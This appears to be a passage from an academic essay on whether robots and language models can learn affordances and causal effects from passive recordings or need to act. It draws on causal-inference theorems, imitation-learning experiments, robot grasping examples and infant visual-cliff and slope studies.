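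Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, found that models learn to use cues from a described or pictured scene to predict the matching word, and traced this to components in the models' middle layers. Floridi and colleagues answer that a picture is itself a representation, so the model has only linked one representation to another. They say the same of today's robots, which process sensor data. Their argument therefore fits awkwardly with the view that models need to act, because it implies that acting isn't enough to supply grounding, even for a robot that had poured soup a thousand times.

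People learn about most hazards from others: few have touched a live wire or drunk bleach, but they avoid both because they were warned. A model and an experienced parent should agree about the marble if the record is accurate and covers the case. Floridi and colleagues expect failures where the training text is sparse, inconsistent or wrong. When the record doesn't cover an object, a person can pick it up and try it, but a model that only reads can't. Floridi and colleagues' criterion is less helpful for finding out how models cope in such cases. It would count a model's proposal of a new use as a hallucination if nobody could have derived it from existing writing, even if the use worked.

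### Unrecorded uses and unusual bodies

A passive learner should be able to work out some uses that nobody has recorded. Perhaps no one has written about carrying water in a bicycle helmet, but plenty of people have written that helmets are hollow, that vents let water through and that tape can cover holes. If conceptual role theory is right, a model should be able to combine these facts. The view is easier to challenge when the use depends on an amount that nobody wrote down, such as how much water the tape will hold back. A passive learner may learn from other people's records how to run an experiment, but it would have to act to get the result.

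Bodies are a harder problem, because writers rely on readers having bodies like theirs. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, compare a word to an index into a codebook that a community shares. Text contains the indices and the relations among them, but the content comes from the receiver's senses. For example, a writer who calls something "easy to open" leaves the reader to work out what kind of hand would be opening it, and a robot that has learned only from people's writing will tend to assume a human hand.

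Written records may cover a baby's body better than the robot's. Parents and doctors have written a great deal about what babies can choke on, though babies write nothing themselves. Hardly anyone has written about what a particular two-fingered gripper will drop, and the gripper may be newer than the training data. Measurements can sometimes fill the gap. For example, a model that knew Warren's ratio and a robot's leg length could calculate which steps the robot might climb. Whether the robot can open the soup jar is harder to calculate, because it depends on how its fingertips slip on a wet lid.

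## The view that passive data gives the function and acting gives the fit to a body

According to the mixed view, a robot can learn from recordings what lids, jars and mugs do and how people handle them, and use a little practice to learn what its own body can manage. For example, by trying, it could find out in a minute whether its gripper slips on a wet lid.

Many roboticists work on this assumption, though they may not think of it as a view about concepts. Ye and colleagues report that most world action models, which predict how a scene will change and how a robot's actions will change it, train in two stages. They learn first from large amounts of video with no record of actions, then from data that includes the actions. V-JEPA 2, for example, learned first from over a million hours of internet video.

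Ye and colleagues say that video alone provides mainly observational knowledge rather than executable knowledge. A model with observational knowledge can predict that a lid will come off a jar. Executable knowledge also includes which action gets the lid off and whether a particular body can perform it. *Physical AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction about drawers. A picture may be enough for a robot to recognise a drawer, but a film of the drawer opening may not show how hard someone pulled. To learn to open one, the robot also needs data on the commands, the moments of contact and the resulting motion.

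The popularity of two-stage training is only weak evidence for the mixed view. Ye and colleagues note that nobody has systematically isolated what each kind of data contributes, and that some models trained only on robot data also perform well.

### Splitting an affordance in two

*Building an Affordances Map with Interactive Perception* (2019) defines an affordance as the probability that an action will have a certain effect on something with certain visible features. The definition has no term for the robot, which does no harm as long as the robot that learns the probabilities is also the one that uses them. A household with adults, a baby and a robot needs another term. The affordance then becomes

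$$P(e \mid o, a, b)$$

where $e$ is the effect, $o$ the object, $a$ the action and $b$ the body that performs it.

The mixed view divides this probability into a part that all agents share and a part that depends on the body. *Agent-Exploitation Affordances* (2026) suggests where to divide it by describing an affordance as a meeting between an agent capable of grasping and an object disposed to be graspable. A learner can learn the object's disposition by watching others. The agent's capability depends on a few measurements of its body, such as reach, grip width, strength and fingertip friction. In Warren's stair study, for example, the ratio of 0.88 was the same for short and tall people, and only their leg length differed.

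Different bodies may also need different actions to produce the same effect. *Cross-Embodied Affordance Transfer through Learning Affordance Equivalences* (2024) treats two robots' actions as equivalent if the actions have the same effect on an object. A person may lift a mug by hooking a finger through the handle, while a gripper pinches the rim. A robot that watches the person can learn that the mug can be lifted, but it still has to learn how to lift the mug with its own gripper.

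*VLAff* (Kawaharazuka and Okada, 2026) puts this division into practice. It uses first-person videos of people to train a model that predicts where to touch an object, how to grasp it and what path to move it along. A later step uses the three-dimensional layout of the scene to convert these predictions into actions for a robot. By Ye and colleagues' count, the training set had 204,000 episodes, none of which required a robot.

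*World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023) argues that each agent must learn action possibilities for itself, because they depend on the agent as well as the environment. The mixed view starts from the same premise, but if it is right, this conclusion follows only for the part that depends on the body.

### A few trials with mugs

Suppose that a robot has watched people lift thousands of mugs and has read about many more. It can estimate a mug's width $w_o$ and mass $m_o$ by looking at it. It has also learned that an agent can lift a mug if its grip is wide enough and strong enough. If $W_b$ is the widest object that the robot's gripper can close around and $M_b$ is the heaviest that it can hold, then roughly

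$$P(\text{lifted} \mid o, a, b) \approx \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w_o < W_b \text{ and } m_o < M_b \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The rule and the facts about the mug are the same for every agent that uses this kind of grip. Only $W_b$ and $M_b$ belong to the robot. Suppose the manufacturer states that the gripper opens to 9 cm and that each of its two fingers presses with a force $N$ of 10 newtons. The robot still doesn't know the friction coefficient $\mu$ between its fingertips and a glazed mug, which determines the heaviest mug it can hold:

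$$M_b = \frac{2\mu N}{g}$$

Here $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 m/s². If $\mu$ could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, the limit could be from about 400 g to 1,200 g. The robot might be able to lift only empty mugs, or it might be able to lift a large one full of coffee.

The robot tries an 800 g mug, which slips. It then tries mugs of 600 g and 700 g and holds both. After three trials, it knows its limit is between 700 g and 800 g, and it can judge almost any glazed mug without touching it. A robot without the recordings would also have to discover that width and weight matter and learn to estimate them by eye, which would probably take far more trials.

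These numbers are illustrative, but some robots do keep such records. The system in *SEEK* (2026) stores the measured effect of every action it carries out, expected or not. On its next attempt, it reuses this evidence and the procedures it kept, but locates objects from new observations.

Friction also shows that function and fit to a body aren't entirely separate. It depends on both surfaces, so the robot's limit for a glazed mug may be wrong for a rough one, and water changes both limits. *Towards a logic of affordances* (Gruszczyński, Menchón and colleagues, 2025) defines an affordance as a relationship among an actor, an object and their environment, and the kitchen's wetness is part of the environment. If the robot needs three trials for each combination of surface and wetness, "a few trials" may become many.

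### Grounding by interaction

In 2008, the neuropsychologists Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza made a similar proposal about people, which they called "grounding by interaction". They argued that concepts are abstract, meaning that the brain does not store them as sensations or movements, but that sensory and motor information enriches a concept when someone uses it. On this view, someone who lost the motor information about hammers would still have a concept of a hammer, but a poorer one.

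Mahon later wrote that the mind needs "something like a clutch" so that it can think without involving the body. Barsalou, one of the psychologists behind the HIPE theory, discusses this remark in *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends*, where he defends the view that concepts draw on the senses and movement. The two sides are closer than this disagreement suggests. According to the glossary *What we mean when we say semantic*, theories of grounded cognition often add more abstract representations to the sensory and motor ones.

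Evidence from the brain is mixed. *The experiential basis of concepts* describes findings that patients with motor cortex damage can still understand action verbs. It also describes a meta-analysis of nearly 120 neuroimaging studies, which concluded that bodily experience may underlie concrete concepts, while abstract ones depend more on language, emotion and social associations. "Container" and "tool" are fairly concrete, so the case for a clutch may be weaker for them than for a concept such as justice.

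The parallel with machines is also limited. The people Mahon and Caramazza describe, like Aizawa's temporarily paralysed patients, have mostly spent years handling things. But the mixed view of machines depends on a claim about how a learner first acquires concepts.

### More than a handful of numbers

People who think learners must act respond that a few measurements leave out much about a body. Ye and colleagues list differences between human and robot hands in joints, fingertip shape, softness, motors, sensors, friction and force limits. Researchers can convert a person's hand movements into movements for a robot hand, but a motion that looks right may still exceed the robot's abilities or fail to produce a stable grip.

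In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks criticises companies that train humanoid robots on videos of people's hands, because the videos leave out essential information about force and touch. Ken Goldberg, another roboticist, told The Robot Report that pictures of people doing things don't show the detailed motions either.

This objection also affects the shared part, since how hard someone has to squeeze a mug depends partly on the mug. However, some of the missing information may be recoverable from video. Ye and colleagues describe EgoTac, a system that learned from over 5.7 million pairs of images and touch measurements to estimate contact forces from ordinary first-person video. Its average error was below 0.06 newtons on data like its training data. People had to measure real contact to train the system, but a later learner could use its estimates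 without touching anything.

Fine control can also require far more than a few trials. For assembly tasks that demand high precision, Ye and colleagues report a relation between the number of demonstrations $N$ that a robot needs to reach a given success rate and the precision $P$ that the task demands:

$$\log N \propto \frac{1}{P - c}$$

If $P$ is the largest error the task allows, $c$ is the error the whole system, including its sensors, cannot go below. Halving the gap between $P$ and $c$ doubles $\log N$, so a robot that needed 100 demonstrations would need 10,000. Better sensors can lower $c$, so improving the body can sometimes replace collecting more data.

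Defenders of the mixed view can reply that this concerns execution more than concepts. Three trials may be enough for the robot to judge which mugs it can lift, even if it needs thousands of demonstrations to lift them smoothly. This reply is reasonable for a robot choosing a container, but it makes the view more modest. Song, Bai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* that predicting an affordance doesn't ensure that a robot can carry out the action, so a robot that chose the right mug could still drop it.

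### Writing the body into the prompt

Defenders of the passive-data view object that if a short list of numbers can describe the body, someone can include those numbers in the prompt. The robot's manufacturer already publishes the width and strength of its gripper. An engineer could measure the friction and add it, and then the model would not have to act.

Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez (2026), in *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies*, tested how well this works. They gave three vision-language models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) a short description of a robot and images of everyday objects. One robot was a cylinder 0.5 m high that could scoop up objects lighter than 1 kg and no wider than 0.3 m. Five others could push, pick, lift, cut or collect things. The models had to identify the objects and list what the robot could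 do with them, and the researchers compared their answers with people's labels for 100 kinds of object.

The models seldom claimed that a robot could do something it couldn't, but they often missed things it could do. They missed the most when the task involved a new use of a tool or an unusual way of handling an object. A specific description of the body seemed to help. When the prompt said only that the robot was humanoid and had the same abilities as a person, the models tended to list other human actions and leave out pushing. They did better at identifying pushing when the prompt spelled out the robot's abilities.

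This partly supports the objection, but most of the six robots were imagined modifications of an existing one, so the labels recorded what people thought each robot could do. A miss could also mean that a model overlooked an object or listed a different action for it, rather than that it judged the robot unable to handle it. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Missing an affordance is fairly harmless if it means the robot leaves a mug on the table. It would be dangerous if the robot omitted a marble from a list of things that could hurt the baby, but Jones and colleagues didn't test hazards.

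The robot can use numbers from a prompt only if someone has measured them and they are still correct. Fingertips wear smooth and lids get wet, so a robot that detects a slip and adjusts has an advantage over one that relies on old measurements. The mixed view is most plausible for properties that change or that nobody has thought to measure.

### Where the three views part

The mixed view is testable only if its defenders specify which results would count against it. Otherwise, they can attribute every success to the recordings and every failure to the body. The view would be weakened if models with plenty of relevant data kept failing questions that don't depend on a body, such as whether a cup without a bottom holds water. It would also be weakened if robots that had learned from recordings needed just as many trials as robots that hadn't. If written measurements worked as well as trials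 even for worn fingertips and wet lids, the passive-data view would be the better one.

The table sets out what each view predicts in five areas.

| Area | Action-required view | Passive-data view | Mixed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal learning | Learners that only watch will mistake things that occur together for causes, and more recordings will not correct this | Recordings of what people did and what happened next will usually be enough to predict the effects of actions | Watching will reveal most effects, with errors where the result depends on force or on the learner's body |
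| People who cannot act | They will have serious gaps in their knowledge of what objects are for | They will know what objects are for and much about how to handle them | They will know what objects are for but less about how to handle them |
| Novel-use tests | Passive models will fail when nobody has recorded the use | Passive models will succeed when they can combine recorded facts | Passive models will succeed for typical human bodies and do worse for unusual ones |
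| Robots with little action data | They will perform poorly however much video they have seen | They will perform well if they have an accurate description of their body | They will improve quickly in the first few trials, and faster than robots without passive training |
| Goal specification | Systems that have not acted will misunderstand "container", "tool" and "hazard" in unfamiliar cases | Systems will understand these words about as well as the records allow | Systems will understand the purpose but may choose objects they cannot handle or misjudge what is dangerous for a different body |

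## Whether watching can reveal what an action would cause

A theorem about causal learning supports the action-required view. A learner that only watches sees what happened when people chose to act. To act well, it has to know what would happen if it acted, including in cases where people would have held back. The outcomes it observed can differ greatly from the outcomes its own actions would have, even if it has unlimited, accurate recordings.

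### Four burns in 604 grasps

Suppose a camera records 1,000 pans in a kitchen, and 400 of them are hot. People grasp all 600 cold pans with their bare hands, and also 4 of the hot ones, by mistake. Hot pans always burn a bare hand and cold ones never do. The recordings therefore contain 604 grasps and 4 burns:

$$P(\text{burn} \mid \text{grasp}) = \frac{4}{604} \approx 0.7\%$$

This correctly predicts how often people who grasp a pan get burned. But anyone who grasped a pan at random would have a 40% chance of a burn:

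$$P(\text{burn} \mid do(\text{grasp})) = \frac{400}{1000} = 40\%$$

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the $do$ notation to mark an intervention. A person's decision to grasp a pan is evidence that the pan is cold, but a random grasp is not. Temperature is a confounder here, meaning it influences both the action and the outcome.

The example illustrates a problem with teaching robots about hazards from video. The better people are at avoiding a hazard, the safer it looks in recordings of them. More footage of the same kitchen would only make the 0.7% estimate more precise.

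A learner can correct the figure if the recordings include whatever people went by. Suppose that the hot pans are all on lit stoves, the cold ones are not, and people look at the stove before they reach. The learner can then work out the burn rate separately for lit and unlit stoves, and weight each rate by its share of all the pans, including the ones nobody touched:

$$P(\text{burn} \mid do(\text{grasp})) = \frac{4}{4} \times 0.4 + \frac{0}{600} \times 0.6 = 40\%$$

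Statisticians call this back-door adjustment. It works here only because of the four mistakes. If nobody had grasped a pan on a lit stove, the first fraction would be 0/0, which is undefined.

Now suppose that the pans came out of an oven at different times, and that people feel the warmth as they reach. The camera captures only grasps and burns. A second kitchen could produce the same recordings. In that kitchen only 4 pans are hot, and people grasp all of them along with 600 of the 996 cold ones. They leave the other 396 because they have no use for them. There are still 604 grasps and 4 burns, but grasping a random pan would cause a burn only 0.4% of the time. No analysis of the recordings can distinguish the two kitchens, so the learner can conclude only that the true rate is between 0.4% and 40%, depending on how many of the 396 untouched pans would have burned someone. Touching a few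 of those pans would quickly narrow the range.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) matches Pearl's three levels of causal questions to the everyday activities of seeing, doing and imagining. A question about seeing is how likely a burn is, given that someone grasped a pan. A question about doing is how likely a burn would be if the robot grasped this pan. A question about imagining is what would have happened in a particular past case, such as whether Jane, who left a pan alone, would have burned herself by grasping it. Calling a marble on the floor a hazard is a claim about doing, because it concerns what would happen if the baby got hold of it.

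Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level almost never determine the answers to questions at a higher one. "Almost never" means that if someone drew a system's causal mechanisms at random, the probability of an exception would be zero. Ibeling and Icard (2021) reach a similar result with different mathematics in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*. Neither more data of the same kind nor more computing power removes this limit.

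However, the theorem covers only learners that bring no causal assumptions to the data. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright summarizes this as "no causes in, no causes out". The stove calculation relied on a causal assumption, that people were guided only by the stove. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that assumptions alone are not enough either. A model with a perfect explanation of why people avoid hot pans, but an estimate that only 5% of pans are hot, would put the risk of a random grasp at 5%, whatever the true share.

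Text contains many causal assumptions that a learner can borrow. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) places language models at the level of seeing because they learn from passive text. But much of that text records actions and their results, as proponents of the passive-data view stress. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) adds that scientific writing contains many claims about what happens when someone changes a variable. A model that reads these claims is learning passively from data that is not purely observational.

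Video is less helpful for learning what an action would cause. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, give two conditions under which a log of past behaviour can reveal the effects of actions. The log must record everything that influenced both the actions and the results, and it must cover the actions in question. Logs from many tabletop robots meet the first condition because they contain all the information available to the controller. Films of people usually don't, because they leave out much of what the person sensed, and a second model has to estimate the actions from the images. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) shows that whatever only the expert perceives becomes a hidden confounder for a machine that imitates the expert.

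Much of what a camera misses is what people feel, such as warmth, weight and wetness. That fits the mixed view, according to which watching should fail mainly where the result depends on force or touch. It gives less support to the claim that learners must act, because a thermal camera would solve the oven problem without anyone touching a pan, provided that the recordings still included a few mistakes.

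### Learning to experiment by imitation

A passive learner might also get around the theorem by learning how to run experiments and then running them later. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. Suppose that whenever an expert meets an unfamiliar system, she changes each variable in turn to see what it affects, then uses what she found to reach a goal. The first step is a fixed routine, so a learner can easily copy it. When it follows that routine in a new system, it will produce the causal evidence for itself. It still has to use that evidence well, but the theorem doesn't rule out learning to do so from examples.

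One experiment tested this on simulated systems of five variables, A to E, joined by random causal links. In each episode, agents had five steps to set variables and watch the effects, and then had to make one variable as high as possible. The agents were trained only to predict an expert's actions. D never affected E, even indirectly, in any of the 1,277 causal structures used in training, but in the test episodes the strongest influence on E ran through D. The agents still earned close to the maximum reward, whereas an agent that had memorised which variables mattered in training would have left D alone. Their choices also matched the best strategy more closely than they matched simpler ones, such as changing whichever variable was most correlated with the goal.

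The agents needed to act at test time. They performed much worse when the researchers replaced the experimenting phase with one in which agents only observed the variables. Variety in the training data also mattered. Agents trained on 428 causal structures did less well on new ones, and those trained on 195 did poorly. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which agents that learned by imitation handled the causal structures in their training data but failed on new ones.

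In a second environment, objects varied in colour, shape and texture, and the agent had to discover which of these properties earned a reward. It could use a magic wand to make an object unique in one property, then pick it up and see whether the reward came. Agents learned much better when they were also trained to predict short explanations of each result, for instance that the object was correct because of its unique shape.

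In a related test, the rewarded object was always the odd one out in colour, shape and texture at once, so agents could not tell from the images or rewards which property mattered. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about either shape or texture later chose objects by the property explained. In the kitchen, a cook who said, "I left that one because it felt warm," would likewise add the missing reason to the record.

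Lampinen and colleagues found something similar in Chinchilla, a language model trained only on text. They gave it four worked examples of a written version of the game, in which only two of the three properties ever mattered. Chinchilla could then discover that a new game depended on the third property, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

These systems were small, and every experiment in them was safe. More importantly, the demonstrations were experiments, whereas cooking videos rarely show anyone touching pans to find out which are hot. The results show that a passive learner can acquire a method for finding out what an unfamiliar object does, but it would still have to apply that method in the kitchen.

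### Mistaking an action for evidence

Imitation can go wrong when the expert knows something that the imitator doesn't. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that watches her learns that the opened box always contains the prize, which is a perfect prediction. Then the model has to choose a box itself, without knowing where the prize is. It picks one at random, and its own choice now counts as evidence that the prize is in that box, because in its training data the chosen box was always the right one. If $\theta$ is the location of the prize and $a$ is the chosen box, the model computes

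$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = \sum_{\theta} P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta \mid a) = 1$$

when it should compute

$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(a)) = \sum_{\theta} P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. They distinguish it from ordinary confounding because the model predicts the expert without error and goes wrong only when it starts choosing the actions itself. A robot that learned from a cook with sensitive hands would make the same mistake. After reaching for a pan, it would predict that the pan was cold, because the cook reached only for cold pans.

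The error can also prevent a model from learning from its results. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling game with five levers. The best lever paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knew which was best and pulled it 60% of the time. In three runs of 20 rounds, a model that treated its own past pulls as evidence settled on a wrong lever twice, in one case pulling it 19 times. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, it tried more levers and ended up mostly pulling the best one in all three runs.

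One remedy is to let the model act while a live expert tells it at each step what she would have done. Ortega and colleagues considered the problem unsolved for recorded demonstrations, and a larger dataset doesn't solve it, because every recording lacks the expert's private knowledge. They add that the problem is often negligible in practice, since the model may be able to infer what the expert knew from what it observes.

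The two DeepMind papers differ mainly in what the expert knows at the start. Lampinen's expert learns how the system works during the recorded episode, so an imitator can see the same evidence. Ortega's expert already knows how it works before the episode begins. Most films of people at home are closer to Ortega's case, because someone who has cooked for years doesn't test her pans on camera.

Chat assistants can make the same kind of mistake with their own words. In Ortega and colleagues' imagined example, a fast-food assistant guesses that the menu has cheeseburgers and then treats its guess as information. A model that could tell its own words from other people's could better avoid this. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found that models can do so to some extent after post-training, the later phase that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models' uncertainty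 about the next word, measured as entropy, was three to four times lower when they were continuing their own text. The original text predictor in the study showed no such difference. But this ability may not prevent delusions, because a model that is more confident after its own words could also be less likely to abandon a wrong guess.

### What a competent agent must have learned

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) examines what an agent must know if it makes good decisions even after interventions change its surroundings. Imagine an assistant that advises people which pans are safe to grasp. Someone might move hot pans to a cold stove, or a power cut might leave every stove cold. The assistant is told what has changed but gets no further training. Richens and Everitt prove that if its advice stays close to the best possible after every such change, it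 must have learned an approximate causal model of the kitchen. Their proof shows how to recover the model from the agent's behaviour alone, by finding the mixtures of changes at which its decision switches.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result about agents that pursue goals in several steps. Let $P$ be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and $\hat{P}$ the probability that someone could recover from the agent's choices. Suppose that the agent can handle goals with up to $n$ steps, and that it succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. Then

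$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an agent that handles 101 steps with $\delta = 0.1$, if the true burn risk is 40%, the risk implied by its choices must be between about 33% and 47%. But if a jar cracks only once in 250 pours, the permitted error is about 0.9 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.4% risk itself, so the agent could meet the standard while acting as if the jar never cracked. Competence at ordinary tasks doesn't guarantee knowledge of rare hazards. Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action need no such model.

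Neither theorem covers how the agent got its knowledge. Richens and Everitt stress that theirs holds however the agent was trained, but that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined. Recordings of the oven kitchen therefore could not by themselves produce an assistant that gave good advice after every change. If a model that had never acted did give such advice, it must have got the causal knowledge from somewhere else, perhaps from what people wrote. In Richens and colleagues' own experiment, the agents learned from logs of random actions. That training was passive, but random actions have no hidden reasons behind them, so a log of random grasps would have contained the correct burn rate of 40%.

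The first theorem covers only decisions that don't alter the environment, such as giving a diagnosis. The second assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes this assumption.

### Recent models as experimenters

Language models have become better at the reasoning that the pans require, at least when the problem is written out for them. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) tested them on newly generated causal puzzles. GPT-4 correctly answered 38% of 74 questions about back-door adjustment, and GPT-5.2 correctly answered 81%. But on one set of questions about imagined alternatives, the score fell from 67% to 62%.

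Knowing the rules doesn't ensure that a model will use experimental results well. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) found that a language model given the results of interventions correctly identified which of two variables was the cause in 41 of 50 tests. When the prompt also contained ordinary correlations, the model was right in only 18 and got the direction backwards in 19. A household robot could have the same problem if its prompt were full of observations of people calmly picking up pans.

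Other results are more favourable. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave people and models four objects and a machine that some of the objects could switch on. In the harder version, the machine started only when all the right objects were on it together. Of the 51 adults who chose their own tests, 34 worked out both the rule and which objects mattered. GPT-5 did so in 22 of 24 trials, while an older DeepSeek chat model did so in only one. GPT-5's success suggests that Lampinen's finding extends to larger models, although GPT-5 also had some interactive training. Models released since these tests may do better.

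The same study compared people who acted with people who watched. Each watcher saw all of one active participant's tests and their results. In the harder version, 69% of the active participants identified the right objects, compared with 45% of the watchers. Pearl's levels can't explain this gap, because both groups saw the results of the same interventions. A third group proposed their own tests but saw the results of someone else's, and only 12% of them succeeded. For these adults, acting seems to have helped because it let them answer the question they had in mind, which a recording would let them do only by chance.

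## How infants and animals learn about drop-offs, containers and grasping

Infants and young animals have handled far fewer things than adults, so they are a better test of whether watching is enough, although even they are rarely completely passive. People who think learning requires action often cite an experiment on kittens that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963.

### Kittens in a carousel

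Held and Hein raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark and then put each pair in a lit, striped drum for three hours a day. One kitten walked in a harness at one end of a pivoting bar, which carried the other kitten in a small box at the opposite end. Both saw roughly the same scenes, but only the walking kitten controlled how those scenes changed.

The researchers then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, which Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk had devised a few years earlier. A visual cliff is a sheet of strong glass with a checked pattern directly under one half and far below the other, so one side looks like a floor and the other like a drop. The kittens that had walked stepped down on the shallow side consistently. The kittens that had ridden chose the deep side about as often as the shallow one. They also failed to stretch out their paws when someone lowered them towards a table. But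 they weren't blind, since their pupils reacted to light and their eyes followed moving objects.

A follow-up that Hein and colleagues published in 1970 suggests that the passive kittens' deficit was narrower than a failure to learn what a drop is. In alternating sessions, each kitten walked with only one eye open and rode with only the other open. On the visual cliff, it avoided the deep side when it used the eye it had walked with, but failed when it used the other eye. A kitten that simply lacked a concept of a drop should have failed with either eye. These kittens instead lacked a connection between the view from the eye they had ridden with and the control of their feet. Hein also found that kittens had to learn the skill of guiding their walking by sight before they could learn to guide a reaching paw by sight.

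The passive kittens in the 1963 experiment behaved normally after two days of freedom in a lit room. This seems to fit the mixed view, that a little practice completes what watching began, though watching may have contributed nothing. In another of the 1970 experiments, kittens that had first ridden passively needed significantly more hours to learn to extend a paw towards an approaching surface than kittens that had always walked. Riding may have taught them that their leg movements did not affect what they saw. A model trained on recordings would not learn this, because it makes no movements during training.

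Other researchers had trouble replicating the carousel result. Walk and colleagues suspected in 1988 that the passive kittens had been bored. They let some immobile kittens watch toy cars race around a track, and let others drive a small cart by lifting their heads. Both groups later told the deep side from the shallow one, while kittens that had seen as much light but nothing to hold their attention did not. Since the kittens that watched the cars never walked during training, walking can't be necessary for this kind of depth perception. But they did choose where to look, which a model trained on someone else's video cannot do.

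Some animals need little or no practice to avoid drop-offs. Simply Psychology's *Visual Cliff Experiment (Gibson & Walk, 1960)* reports that chicks, lambs and young goats never crossed to the deep side, and froze when someone placed them there. These animals show that avoiding a drop doesn't require trial and error. But their avoidance seems to come mostly from evolution, so it isn't evidence that an individual can learn about drops by watching.

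Held found a similar advantage for self-movement in adults who wore prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. They adapted when they walked around but not when an experimenter pushed them in a wheelchair. Several later studies found that people could adapt without moving themselves, or even without moving at all. The psychologist Irving Rock concluded that self-movement matters only because it provides certain information. If he is right, the next questions are what that information is and whether a recording could contain it.

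### Babies at the edge

Gibson and Walk also tested 36 human infants, whose mothers called to them from each side of the cliff in turn. Of the 27 who left the central board, only three crawled onto the deep side. But all these infants were old enough to crawl, so the experiment couldn't show whether crawling had made them wary. Joseph Campos, a developmental psychologist, avoided this problem by lowering younger infants onto the glass. Their hearts slowed on the deep side, so they could evidently see a difference between the two sides. A slowing heart is usually a sign of interest rather than fear.

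Infants begin to fear and avoid drop-offs at around nine months, and neither falls nor the development of depth perception explains the change, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Do Babies Learn to Be Wary of Heights?* To find the cause, Audun Dahl, Campos and colleagues randomly assigned infants who couldn't yet crawl either to learn to drive a small powered cart or to receive no such training in *The Epigenesis of Wariness of Heights* (2013). The drivers became significantly warier of heights. Smithsonian magazine's *Babies Aren't Afraid of Heights Until They Start Crawling* reports that the drivers' heart rates rose at the drop-off, while the other infants' did not.

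The drivers had also improved at visual proprioception, the use of vision to sense one's own movement. When people move forward, the scene streams past at the edges of their view, and they use this to keep their balance. At the edge of a drop, the nearby surfaces that normally stream past are missing, so an infant who has come to rely on them may suddenly feel unsteady. Dahl and colleagues found that the improvement in visual proprioception statistically accounted for the link between driving and wariness. One of the researchers says in Medical Xpress' *Research investigates how infants learn to become wary of heights* (2015) that the infants are really wary of losing their balance.

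Because infants were randomly assigned, this is stronger evidence than a correlation between crawling and fear. However, the comparison group didn't ride as passengers along the same routes, so the drivers differed from them in what they saw as well as in controlling the cart. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of control, as Held and Hein tried to do. It also mainly concerns motivation, since the infants could see that one side was deeper even before they could crawl, and driving gave them a reason to care about the depth.

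Karen Adolph studied a different kind of learning, in which infants discover which surfaces their own bodies can manage. She followed infants from their first weeks of crawling until after they began to walk, and repeatedly encouraged them to go down slopes of varying steepness while an experimenter stood ready to catch them. New crawlers plunged headfirst down slopes that were far too steep. Over weeks of crawling, they became much better at judging which slopes they could manage, and avoided the rest or slid down. When they started to walk, they went straight over the edges of slopes they had refused as crawlers. Within a single session, some refused a steep slope when they started on hands and knees but attempted it when they started upright.

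The infants had evidently not learned a general rule that steep slopes are dangerous. Adolph found something similar for sitting and crawling at the edge of a gap. These results are among the best evidence that affordances not only depend on the body but are also learned relative to it, and they fit the mixed view's claim that acting teaches what one's own body can do. But infants needed weeks of practice and had to start again when their posture changed, whereas the robot in the earlier mug example found its limit in three trials. The infants were learning to perceive their limits and control their bodies at the same time, so a learner that already understood slopes might need less practice.

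Adolph also doubts that fear keeps experienced infants back. In 2014 she, Kari Kretch and Vanessa LoBue argued that infants avoid a drop because they perceive that they can't manage it, and that infants at an edge often look calm or cheerful as they explore it and find another way down. Campos's group and Adolph's agree that experience of moving matters, but disagree about whether it mainly produces an emotion or a perceptual skill.

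An infant who avoids a drop may still not realise that it is dangerous for anyone else. *Dangerous Ground* (Liu, Pepe and colleagues, 2022) tested this by showing infants a cartoon character that jumped over trenches and never fell. The jumps were identical, and only the depth of the trench varied. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect. In one experiment, 42 infants aged 12 to 15 months looked for an average of 22.4 seconds when the character chose the deeper of two trenches and 17.6 seconds when it chose the shallower one, so they seem to have expected it to take the safer route. Ten-month-olds showed the same looking pattern in the laboratory but not in an online version of the test.

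Liu and colleagues describe two ways in which an infant might represent danger. The simpler is a fixed penalty for jumping over something deep. In the richer version, the infant considers the various outcomes $S_i$ that an action $A$ could have:

$$U(A) = \sum_i P(S_i \mid A)\,R(S_i) - C(A)$$

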